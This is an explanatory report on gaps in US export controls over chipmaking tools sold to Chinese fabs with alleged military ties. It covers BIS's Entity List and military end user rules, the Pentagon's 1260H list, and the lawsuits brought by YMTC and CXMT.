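# Enforcement gaps in US export controls on chipmaking equipment sold to military-linked Chinese fabs

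## What equipment is at issue, who sells it and who restricts it?

US export controls on chipmaking equipment limit which machines, parts and services companies may supply to chip factories, or fabs, in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), its rules for civilian goods and for "dual-use" goods that also have military applications. BIS justified the controls in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) by arguing that a Chinese industry able to make advanced chips would help China modernize its armed forces, design weapons and run mass surveillance.

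Fabs that the US government ties to the Chinese military have kept buying chipmaking equipment despite the controls. China spent $38 billion with the world's five leading toolmakers in 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which gathered sales data from all five. The committee did not look for illegal sales and alleged none. It blamed the sales on gaps in the rules, looser controls in allied countries, licenses that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had granted to restricted firms, and a shortage of staff and money at BIS. How much each of these matters depends on what the machines do and which rules cover them.

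### How a fab makes a chip

A fab makes many identical chips at once on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across in modern plants. It builds the chips in layers, repeating much the same cycle of steps dozens of times.

The cycle starts with deposition, in which a machine lays a very thin film of insulating, conducting or semiconducting material over the wafer. Lithography then sets the pattern. A machine called a track coats the film with a light-sensitive resist, a lithography scanner projects light through a patterned mask, and the track develops the resist so that parts of it wash away. Etching, mostly with reactive plasma, removes the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. For the layers that form transistors, the fab also fires charged atoms such as boron into the silicon to change how it conducts, a step called ion implantation, and then heats the wafer to repair the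 damage. Between steps, the fab cleans the wafer and inspects it for defects and misalignment, since an error in one layer can ruin everything built above it. The Select Committee counts more than a hundred different pieces of equipment needed to make a single chip.

Lithography determines how fine a chip's features can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion scanners sharpen the image by shining light through a film of water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use a much shorter wavelength and cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. The Netherlands, home of the only company that sells EUV scanners, has kept them out of China, so DUV immersion scanners are the best that Chinese fabs can buy. A fab can use one to print finer features than its design suggests by exposing the same layer several times, with extra deposition and etching in between. The Select Committee singles out two older immersion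 models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which suit 28 nm production but can help a fab reach 7 nm. Many etchers, deposition machines and inspection tools are similarly "node-agnostic", meaning they can make both old and new generations of chip, and a customs form does not show which generation a machine will be used for.

### The five toolmakers

Five companies hold 80 to 85 percent of the world chipmaking equipment market. ASML, from the Netherlands, dominates lithography with a share of about 83 percent; its Japanese rivals Canon and Nikon compete mainly in older generations. Applied Materials, the most diversified of the three American firms, sells ion implanters and tools in almost every other segment except lithography and tracks. Lam Research, also American, concentrates on etching, deposition and cleaning. Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with Lam in all three and also sells tracks.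 KLA, the third American company, makes the inspection and measurement tools that fabs use to check whether their other machines are working properly.

The equipment makers' product lines overlap, so a control on one company can shift sales to another. For example, Tokyo Electron can bid for an etching order that Lam has to decline. ASML is an exception because almost no other company can replace it as a supplier.

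Fabs depend on toolmakers long after delivery, because the toolmakers' own engineers do much of the work of replacing worn parts, recalibrating chambers and updating software. The Select Committee concluded that a fab cannot keep its production lines competitive without a continuing commercial relationship with the toolmakers. Restricting servicing therefore gives the US government some control over machines that have already left the country. US persons, meaning American companies as well as individuals, need a BIS license to service tools in a restricted fab that makes advanced chips. In its December 2024 package, BIS also clarified that its controls cover the software keys that unlock a controlled machine or renew the right to use it.

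Chinese suppliers offer a partial substitute. Their share of the domestic market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023, mostly outside lithography. When the Select Committee wrote in 2025, no Chinese company had produced a commercially viable DUV machine. ASML, which does make them, buys its critical optics from a single supplier, the German company Carl Zeiss SMT.

### Chip types and the advanced-node thresholds

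Logic chips process data. They include the central processors in computers and phones, and the processors that train and run AI models. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) holds the data that a processor is working on and loses it when the power goes off. NAND flash keeps data without power and is used for storage in phones and data centers.

The industry ranks logic chips by "node", a figure in nanometers that once described a physical dimension and now roughly indicates a generation, with smaller numbers for newer chips. NAND chips stack memory cells in layers and are usually ranked by the number of layers, while DRAM chips are ranked by how tightly their cells are packed. US rules set a threshold for each type and classify production beyond it as "advanced-node".

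| Chip type | Advanced-node | Older production |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 16/14 nm and below | "Foundational" down from 40 nm to just above 16/14 nm; "legacy" above 40 nm |
| NAND | 128 layers or more | Fewer than 128 layers |
| DRAM | Cell area below 0.0026 square micrometers, density above 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die | Everything else |

The DRAM threshold has changed more than the others. In October 2022 BIS set it at an "18 nanometer half-pitch", a measure of the spacing between repeated features. In December 2024 it replaced that phrase with figures from an industry roadmap, a cell area below 0.0019 square micrometers or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimeter. A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) loosened both figures to cover fabs that it had meant to include but that had fallen outside the rule.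 It explained that the roadmap described a theoretical model and that the 18 nm chips factories actually made had larger cells.

The difference matters for AI because the figures relate to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM dies that feeds data to AI processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Updates on Semiconductor Controls*, a slide presentation on the changes, pairs the December figures with production of HBM3 and the January figures with the older HBM2. The agency added the count of through-silicon vias, the vertical connections that run through each die, because cell size and density alone could not distinguish a fab making HBM2 from one making ordinary memory.

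### The buyers

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest foundry (a manufacturer of chips designed by other companies) and its most advanced maker of logic chips. By 2023 it was making 7 nm chips for Huawei. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) is China's largest NAND maker. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). Hua Hong, a state-backed group in Shanghai, is China's second-largest foundry and works mainly at older nodes.

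Huawei, the telecommunications company, is also China's largest chip designer. The Select Committee describes a network of nominally independent fabs that work for Huawei, among them SwaySure, Pengxinxu, Pengxinwei and SiEn. A holding company of the Shenzhen city government owns the first three, along with SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker that hopes to replace foreign suppliers. The common ownership is easier to document than Huawei's direction of the fabs, and the committee says that Huawei conceals its ties to them.

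### What BIS can control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has authority only over goods and activities that are "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. *Part 734*, which sets the scope of those regulations, covers everything physically in the United States and everything of US origin, wherever it now is. It also covers foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content (for some goods, any amount) or that count as the "direct product" of specified American technology or software.

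Whether equipment is subject to the EAR depends on the product, not the company that sells it. A used American etcher remains subject to the EAR when one Chinese fab transfers it to another, but a new one that an American company builds in Malaysia may not be, unless a foreign direct product rule (FDPR) covers it. BIS wrote such rules for chipmaking tools in 2024 and largely exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls.

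Exporters of goods covered by the EAR need a license, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, only where a specific rule requires one. The regulations also cover ordinary goods, and those on no control list, which BIS labels EAR99, can usually be exported without a license. For chipmaking equipment, the requirement can come from the item, the end use or the end user.

Item controls apply to a machine because of its technical characteristics. Once BIS puts it on the Commerce Control List, exporters need a license to send it to the specified countries, whoever the customer is. These controls cover shipments to anywhere in China of more than three dozen "chokepoint" tools, which are useful only for advanced production. End-use controls apply because of what the customer will do with the goods. Since October 2022, suppliers have needed a license for even ordinary items if they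 know the items are going to a Chinese facility that makes advanced-node chips. End-user controls apply because of who the customer is. The main one is the Entity List, a BIS register of named foreign parties.

An etcher that works equally well for 28 nm and 7 nm chips is not among the chokepoint tools. An American supplier can generally ship it without a license to an unlisted Chinese fab that makes only older chips. The supplier needs a license if it knows that the fab makes 14 nm logic. It also needs one if the buyer is SMIC, regardless of what the plant produces.

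The end-use rule is the most demanding for suppliers because they have to judge what happens inside a customer's plant. Companies commenting on the earlier rules asked the government to name the facilities it meant, and BIS cited those requests as one reason for adding more fabs to the Entity List in December 2024. BIS also published new warning signs for exporters. Under one of them, if a plant's building is connected to another where advanced chips are made, the exporter must treat the two as a single facility unless BIS advises otherwise.

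### Three lists that people confuse

Chinese chipmakers appear on three US government lists, but only the Entity List governs sales of equipment to them. Suppliers need a license, which BIS may grant or refuse, to sell specified goods to a listed company. The list does not stop Americans from buying that company's products.

The Pentagon keeps the 1260H list of "Chinese military companies", named after a section of a 2021 defense law. The list directly affects the Pentagon's own purchasing. Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive, and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) explains that the department may not contract directly with listed companies from June 30, 2026, and from June 30, 2027 it may not buy goods or services that include theirs, even through a contractor. The Treasury's Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List bars US persons from trading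 the publicly traded securities of the companies on it. DLA Piper (2026) traces that ban to an older law that let the president use emergency economic powers, whereas section 1260H only requires the Pentagon to publish names.

A toolmaker can therefore sell to a company on the Pentagon's list, the Treasury's or both without a license, unless a BIS rule requires one. The Select Committee uses "restricted entity" for any company on at least one of the three lists, and for that company's known affiliates. The committee's totals for sales to restricted entities therefore include sales that needed no license.

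CXMT shows that the Pentagon's 1260H list and the Entity List can diverge. The Pentagon added CXMT to its list in January 2025, but late that year the Select Committee described it as the one major Chinese producer of advanced-node chips missing from the Entity List. BIS controls applied to it through the end-use rule instead. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) justifies the military label by citing CXMT's affiliation with China's industry ministry and with the commission that oversees state-owned companies, but mentions no dealings with the armed forces. In February 2026 the Pentagon released a version of the list without CXMT and YMTC, withdrew it within the hour, and kept both companies on the final list in June. CXMT has sued to have its name removed.

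### Timeline

- **December 2020:** BIS adds SMIC to the Entity List.
- **October 2022:** BIS introduces China-wide controls on equipment essential to advanced-node production, together with the end-use rule and limits on support by US persons. It adds more tools a year later.
- **December 2022:** BIS adds YMTC and Pengxinwei to the Entity List. In YMTC's case it cites the risk that the company would divert American technology to Hikvision, a maker of surveillance cameras.
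- **December 2024:** BIS extends its controls to 24 more types of tool and to high-bandwidth memory, creates two foreign direct product rules for equipment, and lists more fabs, including SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn.
- **September 2025:** BIS issues the Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed parties own by 50 percent or more. It suspends the rule that November, after what Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule* (2025) describes as reciprocal concessions in trade talks with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through January 10, 2027.

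## When does a chip fab count as a military end user?

Besides the Entity List, BIS has a military end user rule, which targets foreign armed forces and the companies that support them. Under this rule, an American toolmaker needs a license to sell most chipmaking equipment to a Chinese "military end user" (MEU), even if BIS has never named the company. BIS has mostly not used the rule against China's large chipmakers. The rule depends on what a customer's activities are meant to support, and these fabs make ordinary chips for a wide range of buyers. The public evidence that SMIC, YMTC or CXMT meets the definition is thinner than the phrase "military-linked" implies.

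### What the rule covers

BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* requires suppliers to get a license when they have "knowledge" that their goods are for a military end use or a military end user. The requirement covers every item subject to the EAR for Belarus and Russia, but only the items listed in Supplement No. 2 for Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua and Venezuela. It applies to exports from the United States, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a country.

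BIS's definition of "military end use" covers goods that become part of an item on the US Munitions List, the State Department's catalogue of weapons and other defense articles, or part of one of the less sensitive military items that BIS itself controls. It also covers goods that support or contribute to the development, production, operation, maintenance or repair of such items. An etching machine stays in the fab even if the chips it helps make go into a missile, so a toolmaker has to worry mainly about the "supports or contributes" wording, which is the vaguest part of the definition.

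A "military end user" can be a country's armed services, its national guard or police, or a government intelligence or reconnaissance organization (a separate rule covers military intelligence). The term also includes anyone else, including companies, whose activities are "intended to support" military end uses. A commercial fab can qualify only under this last category.

BIS set no minimum share of military business in its definition of a military end user. Once a fab meets the definition, its suppliers need a license for any item on Supplement No. 2, even a machine for a production line that makes only phone chips. The rule applies to Chinese military end users outside China only if BIS has put them on its published list.

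### Which chipmaking tools are on the list

Supplement No. 2 limits the rule only mildly for chipmaking equipment. BIS enlarged the supplement in April 2020 through the Federal Register's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls for Military End Use* (2020), which also extended the China control from military end uses to military end users. BIS warned exporters that they would need to examine Chinese customers more closely because of the country's "widespread civil-military integration".

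Two of the classifications that BIS added, 3B991 and 3B992, cover much ordinary fab equipment. The Standard Club, a shipping insurer, reproduces the wording of both. 3B991 covers equipment for manufacturing electronic parts and materials that the stricter entry 3B001 does not control, along with specially designed components and accessories. 3B992 covers inspection and testing equipment that 3B002 does not control. An etcher or deposition machine that a fab could use at 28 nm would typically fall under 3B991. BIS also added 3C992, which covers light-sensitive resists tuned to wavelengths between 193 and 370 nm, a range that includes the light used in DUV scanners.

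The most specialized tools fall under stricter export control entries and already need a license to go anywhere in China. The goods outside the military end user rule are mostly EAR99 items, such as generic spare parts and supplies. A Chinese fab that counted as a military end user would therefore need a license for nearly all the American machines it might want. The definition of a military end user limits the rule's use against fabs much more than the list of goods does.

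Licenses would also be hard to get. BIS reviews applications for China under a presumption of denial, meaning it will refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. It applies the same policy when an exporter needs a license for another reason and the goods turn out to be destined for a Chinese military end user. The only license exception covers certain shipments connected with the US government. Applicants must disclose everything they know about the military end use and the customer.

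### Who has to judge the customer

BIS publishes the names of some military end users in the MEU List. It opened the list in December 2020 with 58 Chinese and 45 Russian entries, many of them aerospace companies. The End-User Review Committee, chaired by the Commerce Department, decides who goes on it. The other members come from the State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. To come off the list, a company has to explain to the committee why it is not a military end user.

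BIS's list of military end users is deliberately incomplete. BIS warns exporters that they must still decide whether an unlisted customer in China meets the definition, even if the agency has said nothing about that customer. This is a heavier burden than the Entity List creates, because a sales department can check a name against that list in seconds, while the military end user rule may require research into a customer's owners, products and clients.

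How much a supplier must research a customer depends on the word "knowledge", which the EAR define more broadly than certainty. A supplier has knowledge if it is aware of a high probability that something is true. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that the supplier consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. BIS guidance describes "red flags" that should prompt questions before a shipment, such as a customer who will not say what a product is for, an order that does not suit the buyer's business, or a buyer who turns down routine installation and training. A supplier that sees no red flags can generally rely on what the customer tells it, but it must not "self-blind", BIS's term for cutting off information that would normally reach the company.

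Most of these warning signs apply better to a small trading company than to a chip fab. SMIC has an obvious commercial reason to buy an etcher and will certainly want it installed. Any military use would come further along the supply chain, perhaps from a customer of one of SMIC's customers. A toolmaker's engineers work inside the plant and can often tell what generation of chip it makes, but they have much less reason to know who ordered the chips or what those buyers will build with them.

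Once a researcher has published evidence that a fab works for the armed forces, a toolmaker that has read it will struggle to claim ignorance. The Pentagon's 1260H list may have a similar effect, and DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026) advises businesses to check their customers and suppliers against it. But a 1260H listing does not settle whether a fab is a military end user under the EAR, because the Pentagon applies a different test. Two competent compliance departments could reach opposite conclusions about the same fab, and the more cautious company would probably lose the sale to the other.

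### SMIC and the September 2020 letter

BIS can remove that uncertainty by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a license. Under its rule, BIS can do this when there is an "unacceptable risk" that the goods will end up in a military end use or with a military end user. The agency does not have to show that the supplier knew of any military purpose, or that the customer has done anything yet. The letter can cover any item subject to the EAR, including goods that are not on Supplement No. 2.

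The procedure is quick because BIS does not need to publish a rule or go through the End-User Review Committee. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can issue or direct a specific notice, and may do so orally if a signed letter follows within two working days. But an individual letter binds only the company that receives it. A competitor without a letter has to make its own judgment, and may not know that BIS is worried.

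BIS used this power against SMIC on September 25, 2020. It told American suppliers that exports to the company posed an unacceptable risk of diversion to a military end use in China, and that they needed licenses for specified goods. SMIC confirmed in a stock exchange filing that October that some of its suppliers had received letters covering certain equipment, accessories and raw materials. It denied any relationship with the Chinese military and said it did not manufacture for military end users or end uses. Applied Materials' response to the letter later became part of an enforcement case.

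The best-known public evidence against SMIC appeared a month before the letter. James Mulvenon, a China specialist at the American defense contractor SOS International, reported that SMIC had worked with one of China's largest state defense groups and that researchers at universities tied to the military had designed chips for SMIC's manufacturing processes.

A paper describing a chip designed for an SMIC process is good evidence that its authors expected SMIC to make the chip. Engineers lay out a chip to fit the dimensions and electrical characteristics of one foundry's process, and cannot simply take the finished design to another foundry. But foundries often combine many customers' prototypes on one wafer, so such a chip may represent a tiny amount of production. The papers do not establish that SMIC made chips for weapons in quantity, or that it knew what the researchers wanted them for.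 SOS International also sold services to the US military, so it was not a disinterested party, but others can at least check the academic papers.

BIS did not have to resolve these questions in its letter, because an unacceptable risk was enough. In December 2020 it added SMIC to the Entity List, citing "military-civil fusion" (China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces) and evidence of dealings between SMIC and entities of concern in the Chinese military-industrial complex. BIS did not put SMIC on the MEU List, which it first published days later.

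### What the Pentagon means by a military company

Much of the public argument about whether these fabs are "military" concerns the Pentagon's list. Inclusion under Section 1260H, the law behind the list, depends mainly on a company's owners, affiliations and government support. A company can qualify through ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or to civilian bodies such as the industry ministry, or as a "military-civil fusion contributor". In a ruling on the drone maker DJI, the D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, explained that this category includes companies that knowingly receive state help through science and technology programs initiated by China's military industrial planners. Congress widened it in 2024 to include, among others, companies affiliated with SASAC, the commission that supervises state-owned enterprises.

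A chipmaker can therefore meet the Pentagon's test without making anything for the armed forces. The 2024 amendments also required the Pentagon to give a reason for each listing, and the reasons it gave for the three chipmakers in the June 2026 notice are short.

| Company | On the 1260H list since | Pentagon's stated ground in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC | June 2021 | Indirect ownership by SASAC |
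| YMTC | January 2024 | Indirect ownership by SASAC; indirect affiliation with the industry ministry and with SASTIND, the agency that administers China's defense industry |
| CXMT | January 2025 | Direct and indirect affiliation with the industry ministry; indirect affiliation with SASAC |

The Pentagon names no tie to the PLA for SMIC, YMTC or CXMT, though it does for other companies in the same Federal Register notice. It describes the camera maker Hikvision as directly affiliated with the PLA and the internet company Tencent as indirectly affiliated, and it states that the shipping group COSCO officially acts on the PLA's behalf. It also calls dozens of companies, including the carmaker BYD, military-civil fusion contributors, but does not apply that label to the three chipmakers.

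Sobolik, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that YMTC and CXMT take part in military-civil fusion and that using their chips would expose American defense supply chains to espionage. That may be right, and the Pentagon may hold evidence it cannot release, since the law requires it to publish only the unclassified part of the list. But the published grounds for listing all three fabs concern their ties to the Chinese state. The closest link to weapons production in any of the entries is YMTC's indirect affiliation with SASTIND, which the notice does not explain.

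The brief removal of the two memory makers, YMTC and CXMT, in February 2026 makes the published reasons harder to rely on. DLA Piper found that the only notable difference between the withdrawn February list and the June list was the treatment of these two companies. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that President Trump had a trip to China pending when the February list appeared, that the Pentagon gave little explanation for withdrawing it, and that the omission of the two companies had angered advocates of a harder line on China. The Pentagon reversed itself twice in four months about companies whose factories and owners had presumably changed very little, though this does not prove that diplomacy drove either decision.

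### YMTC's lawsuits

YMTC has challenged both the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. According to Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Sues Pentagon Over Military Designation* (2025), the company complained that the Pentagon had designated it twice, in January 2024 and January 2025, without notice or a chance to respond. Scarcella, covering the suits YMTC filed in December 2025 for Reuters, reports that the company denied any ties to the PLA or the defense sector. YMTC said that its memory was commercial-grade and did not meet military specifications, and that it had never supplied products or technology for military purposes. It also accused the Pentagon of using outdated and inaccurate information to link the company to the industry ministry.

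In a May 2026 filing, the Pentagon claimed to have "substantial" evidence for the designation because YMTC's products have military applications, according to Law360's *Yangtze Memory Technologies Company, Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense et al*. YMTC had told the judge a month earlier that it designed the products solely for civilian commercial and industrial uses.

Flash memory stores data in much the same way in a laptop or a drone, and a chipmaker does not control where every chip goes after a distributor buys it, so its chips could end up in military equipment without its intending that. Under the EAR, a manufacturer is not a military end user just because its product could have a military application. Its activities have to be "intended to support" military end uses. If a possible military application were enough, almost every memory maker in China would qualify.

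YMTC is on the Entity List for a different reason, the risk that it might divert controlled technology to Hikvision, a camera company. BIS had already listed Hikvision in 2019 over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Hikvision also has a military connection, if the Pentagon's June 2026 notice is correct. But the risk of diversion is not evidence that YMTC makes parts for weapons, and the Entity List does not require such evidence.

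Outsiders cannot easily assess the basis for the Hikvision concern because they have only BIS's one-line reason and YMTC's denial. YMTC's law firm, Husch Blackwell, requested records of the listing decision under the Freedom of Information Act in September 2023, and BIS withheld documents. In October 2025, Judge John D. Bates ruled that BIS had not adequately justified withholding them, but he did not decide whether the listing was sound (WorldECR, 2025). YMTC alleges that the government acted on inaccurate information from the company's competitors, and it doubts whether the End-User Review Committee followed its own procedures (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). YMTC has an obvious interest in making these claims.

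YMTC says in its complaint, as Scarcella reports it, that Commerce has never alleged the company violated US export controls. But BIS can add a company to the Entity List because of what it might do, so the absence of a past violation would not make the listing unlawful.

### CXMT's case

CXMT sued the Pentagon on August 28, 2026, after YMTC had also gone to court. AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026) reports CXMT's position that it designs and sells DRAM for civilian and commercial use and has no affiliation with the Chinese military. The company said it had spent more than a year giving the Pentagon information and asking to be removed from the list, but that the department listed it again without adequately explaining the change since February.

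CXMT's central argument, as Notebookcheck describes the filing, is that its designation in the June notice rests entirely on affiliation, with no proof of military use. That accurately describes the published entry, but it is less clear whether the argument helps in court. Congress made affiliation with certain state bodies a sufficient ground for designation, so the Pentagon does not have to prove military use if it can prove the affiliation.

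The company also points out that its chips follow the standard JEDEC specification, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*. JEDEC, an industry body, sets common specifications for memory so that a computer maker can replace one supplier's chips with another's. A standard chip is different from a part designed for a missile, but standardization also makes the chip easy to use in military equipment and makes CXMT's sales records a poor guide to where its memory ends up.

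The public evidence that CXMT meets the EAR's definition of a military end user is weaker than the evidence for SMIC or YMTC. CXMT has been the subject of nothing comparable to the university research on SMIC, and BIS has not published a finding about diversion like the one it made for YMTC.

### What the courts have required so far

Two rulings in August 2026 have improved the memory makers' chances against the Pentagon. The more important one concerns Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, the appeals court held, in an opinion by Judge Garcia (2026), that before finalizing a designation the Pentagon must show a company the unclassified material it plans to use and give it a meaningful opportunity to respond.

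Damage to a company's reputation alone does not trigger the constitutional right to due process. The company must also lose a legal right, and Garcia found that a 1260H listing causes such a loss because other laws disqualify listed companies from Pentagon contracts, from agreements and grants involving Homeland Security funds, and from Energy Department support. The Pentagon objected that companies with advance warning might hide their ownership or move assets. The court replied that the Pentagon had not explained specifically how this would happen with Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew it was under scrutiny. The court also refused to treat the lack of notice as harmless just because Hesai had not identified the evidence it would have submitted.

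YMTC makes a similar complaint about its 2024 and 2025 designations, so the decision should help it. CXMT's position is slightly different because it says it supplied information to the Pentagon for more than a year. Its case may depend on whether the department showed it the relevant material and gave it a real chance to answer. Either company could win on this ground and still be relisted after a better procedure.

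A ruling on the facts would be harder for the Pentagon to repair. On August 7, Chief Judge James Boasberg temporarily barred the department from enforcing its designation of the pharmaceutical services company WuXi AppTec. Ropes & Gray (2026) explains that Boasberg found all three of the Pentagon's rationales factually deficient and thought WuXi was likely to succeed in showing that the decision was arbitrary. The June notice cited WuXi's indirect ownership by SASAC and its indirect affiliation with SASTIND and the PLA. YMTC's entry also relies on indirect ownership by SASAC and indirect affiliation with SASTIND. The underlying facts may be quite different, and a preliminary injunction is not a final judgment. Even so, the decision suggests that a judge may reject a designation that describes a company's state ties in only one sentence.

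These cases will not directly change what toolmakers can sell. If YMTC won against the Pentagon, it would still be on the Entity List, and only its separate suit against Commerce could change that. A victory for CXMT would leave BIS's end-use controls on advanced DRAM fabs in place.

### Why the definition fits commercial fabs poorly

The rule works best for a company whose business is recognizably military. A factory that assembles fighter jets almost certainly buys its machine tools for military production. The rule is harder to apply to a foundry, which makes whatever its customers design, or to a memory maker, whose interchangeable parts pass through distributors and device makers before anyone uses them.

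Suppose a foundry processes 100,000 wafers a month, 200 of which carry chips for a company that builds military radars. On a broad reading, the foundry is a military end user because it knowingly contributes to the production of weapons, and the definition sets no minimum share. Every American supplier would then need a license to sell it any tool on Supplement No. 2, and BIS would presumptively refuse, although 99.8 percent of the wafers have nothing to do with radars. On a narrow reading, the foundry is not a military end user because it intends to serve the general chip market. American tools could then flow to it freely under this rule, even if some were used to make the radar chips. Neither result seems satisfactory, and the rule has no intermediate treatment for a company that does a small amount of military work.

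A reasonable argument for the broad reading is that China's leaders have said they want civilian industry to strengthen the armed forces, and a fab can do so without a separate military division. Proof that a particular tool made a particular weapon's chips will probably never emerge. But exporters have to apply this reading, and they cannot see classified intelligence and have a financial interest in concluding that their customers are civilian. If BIS wants every fab with some military business to lose access to American tools, naming those fabs itself is more dependable than relying on each supplier to reach the same conclusion.

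In July 2024, BIS proposed a broader rule that would have extended the license requirement for military end users to all items subject to the EAR, and to Macau and every country under a US arms embargo. It would have moved contractors and other companies that support the military into a new category, "military support end users", and required a license to export anything on the Commerce Control List to them. It would also have set new limits on the help US persons could give to military and intelligence customers abroad.

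The proposed category would have separated defense suppliers from armies, which the current definition groups together. It would have made less difference to chipmaking equipment, because Supplement No. 2 already covers so many ordinary tools. More importantly, exporters would still have had to work out whether an unlisted fab was supporting the military. BIS took comments until late September 2024 but has not put the change into effect. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, a copy of the regulations checked for updates on August 26, 2026, still contains the limited list of goods that the proposal would have made unnecessary.

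### Why BIS has preferred the Entity List

The Entity List avoids most of these problems. BIS can add a company if it has reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the company has engaged in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. These activities include supporting the military, but also diversion, surveillance and helping another restricted company. BIS was therefore able to add YMTC, a flash memory maker, without first deciding whether it was a military end user.

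An Entity List entry can also cover more goods than an MEU List entry. For a Chinese company on the MEU List, the license requirement covers only the items in Supplement No. 2. An Entity List entry can extend it to everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 spare parts. BIS has also attached some of its foreign direct product rules to particular Entity List entries, which lets it control certain equipment made outside the United States. No equivalent rule applies to Chinese companies through the MEU List.

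The same interagency committee decides which companies go on the Entity List and the Military End User List, so choosing the Entity List makes little procedural difference to BIS. It does allow more flexibility over licenses. The military end user rule prescribes a presumption of denial for China, while the committee can set a different policy in each Entity List entry and vary it by type of equipment. For SMIC, it applied the presumption of denial only to items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nm and below, and left other applications to case-by-case review. Designating the whole company a military end user would have made it harder to restrict SMIC's most advanced production without cutting off its older fabs.

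## How does the Entity List work, and why can a listed fab still be supplied?

Suppliers can sell to a company on the Entity List if BIS grants them a license. The interagency committee that approves each listing also decides how readily BIS should grant licenses. The committee gave SMIC lenient terms in December 2020, and they stayed in place for four years. During that time, two of the five toolmakers filed 262 applications to supply SMIC, and BIS approved more than half.

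### How BIS lists a company

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about foreign parties that might divert American goods to weapons of mass destruction programs, according to its guidance page *Entity List*. BIS later widened the grounds for listing and gave listed parties an explicit right to ask for removal (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008).

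Under the current standard, BIS can list a company if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is in section 744.11 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License requirements that apply to entities*. BIS must have "specific and articulable facts", but it does not have to prove that the company broke a law. The section gives five examples of conduct that qualifies, including supplying parts or financing for conventional weapons and obstructing an end-use check (a visit by US officials to confirm who has an exported item). BIS can also list a company for circumstances the company does not control, such as when its government persistently prevents those checks.

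Any department on the End-User Review Committee can propose adding a company to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires members to vote within 30 days of receiving the proposal unless they all agree to wait. A majority vote is enough to add the company. A department that loses the vote can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the president. CustomsMobile's version of the supplement, which the site checked for updates in August 2026, contains the same procedures.

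BIS then publishes the entry in the Federal Register. The law exempts BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule and invite comments, so a company may learn of its listing only when the notice appears. The restrictions normally start at once, although BIS makes exceptions for goods already in transit. In December 2024, it gave most such shipments until January 2 to arrive.

The committee must be unanimous to remove a company or modify its entry. Tightening a license policy counts as a modification, so a single department can stop the committee from making a lenient entry stricter, unless another department appeals to a higher level. Listing a company on lenient terms is therefore easier than tightening them later. The notices announcing SMIC's terms in 2020 and 2024 give no vote counts, and outsiders cannot tell whether the unanimity rule is why the first terms lasted so long.

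### How a company gets off the list

A listed company can write to the committee's chair to explain why its entry should be removed or changed. To be removed, it has to persuade every department that it has stopped the conduct in question and is unlikely to resume it, or that it no longer poses a significant risk. The company cannot challenge the decision through the ordinary appeals process of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The committee also reviews the whole list once a year, according to BIS.

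BIS does sometimes remove parties from the list. In the same rule that listed SMIC, it removed Ben Gurion University in Israel, which had been on the list for almost 24 years, and three parties in the United Arab Emirates. A fab that BIS listed for what it might do would find it harder to argue for removal. YMTC, for example, would have to convince four or five departments that it is unlikely to pass American technology to Hikvision.

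### What an entry contains

Entries on the Entity List are grouped by country, and each gives a company's name, any aliases and its known addresses. One column shows which goods need a license, and another gives BIS's policy for reviewing applications. BIS lists legal entities individually, so in December 2020 it added SMIC and ten related companies by name. It can also list an address alone if several listed companies use it or if BIS does not know who operates there.

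The license requirement applies whenever a listed company is the purchaser, an intermediate or final recipient, or the end user. The law firm Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Adds Seventy-Seven Parties to Export Blacklist* notes that the company does not have to take possession of the goods. An American supplier therefore needs a license if a trading company buys an etcher on SMIC's behalf. If BIS suspects that an unlisted buyer is a front for a listed one, it can send the supplier an is-informed letter requiring a license for sales to that buyer.

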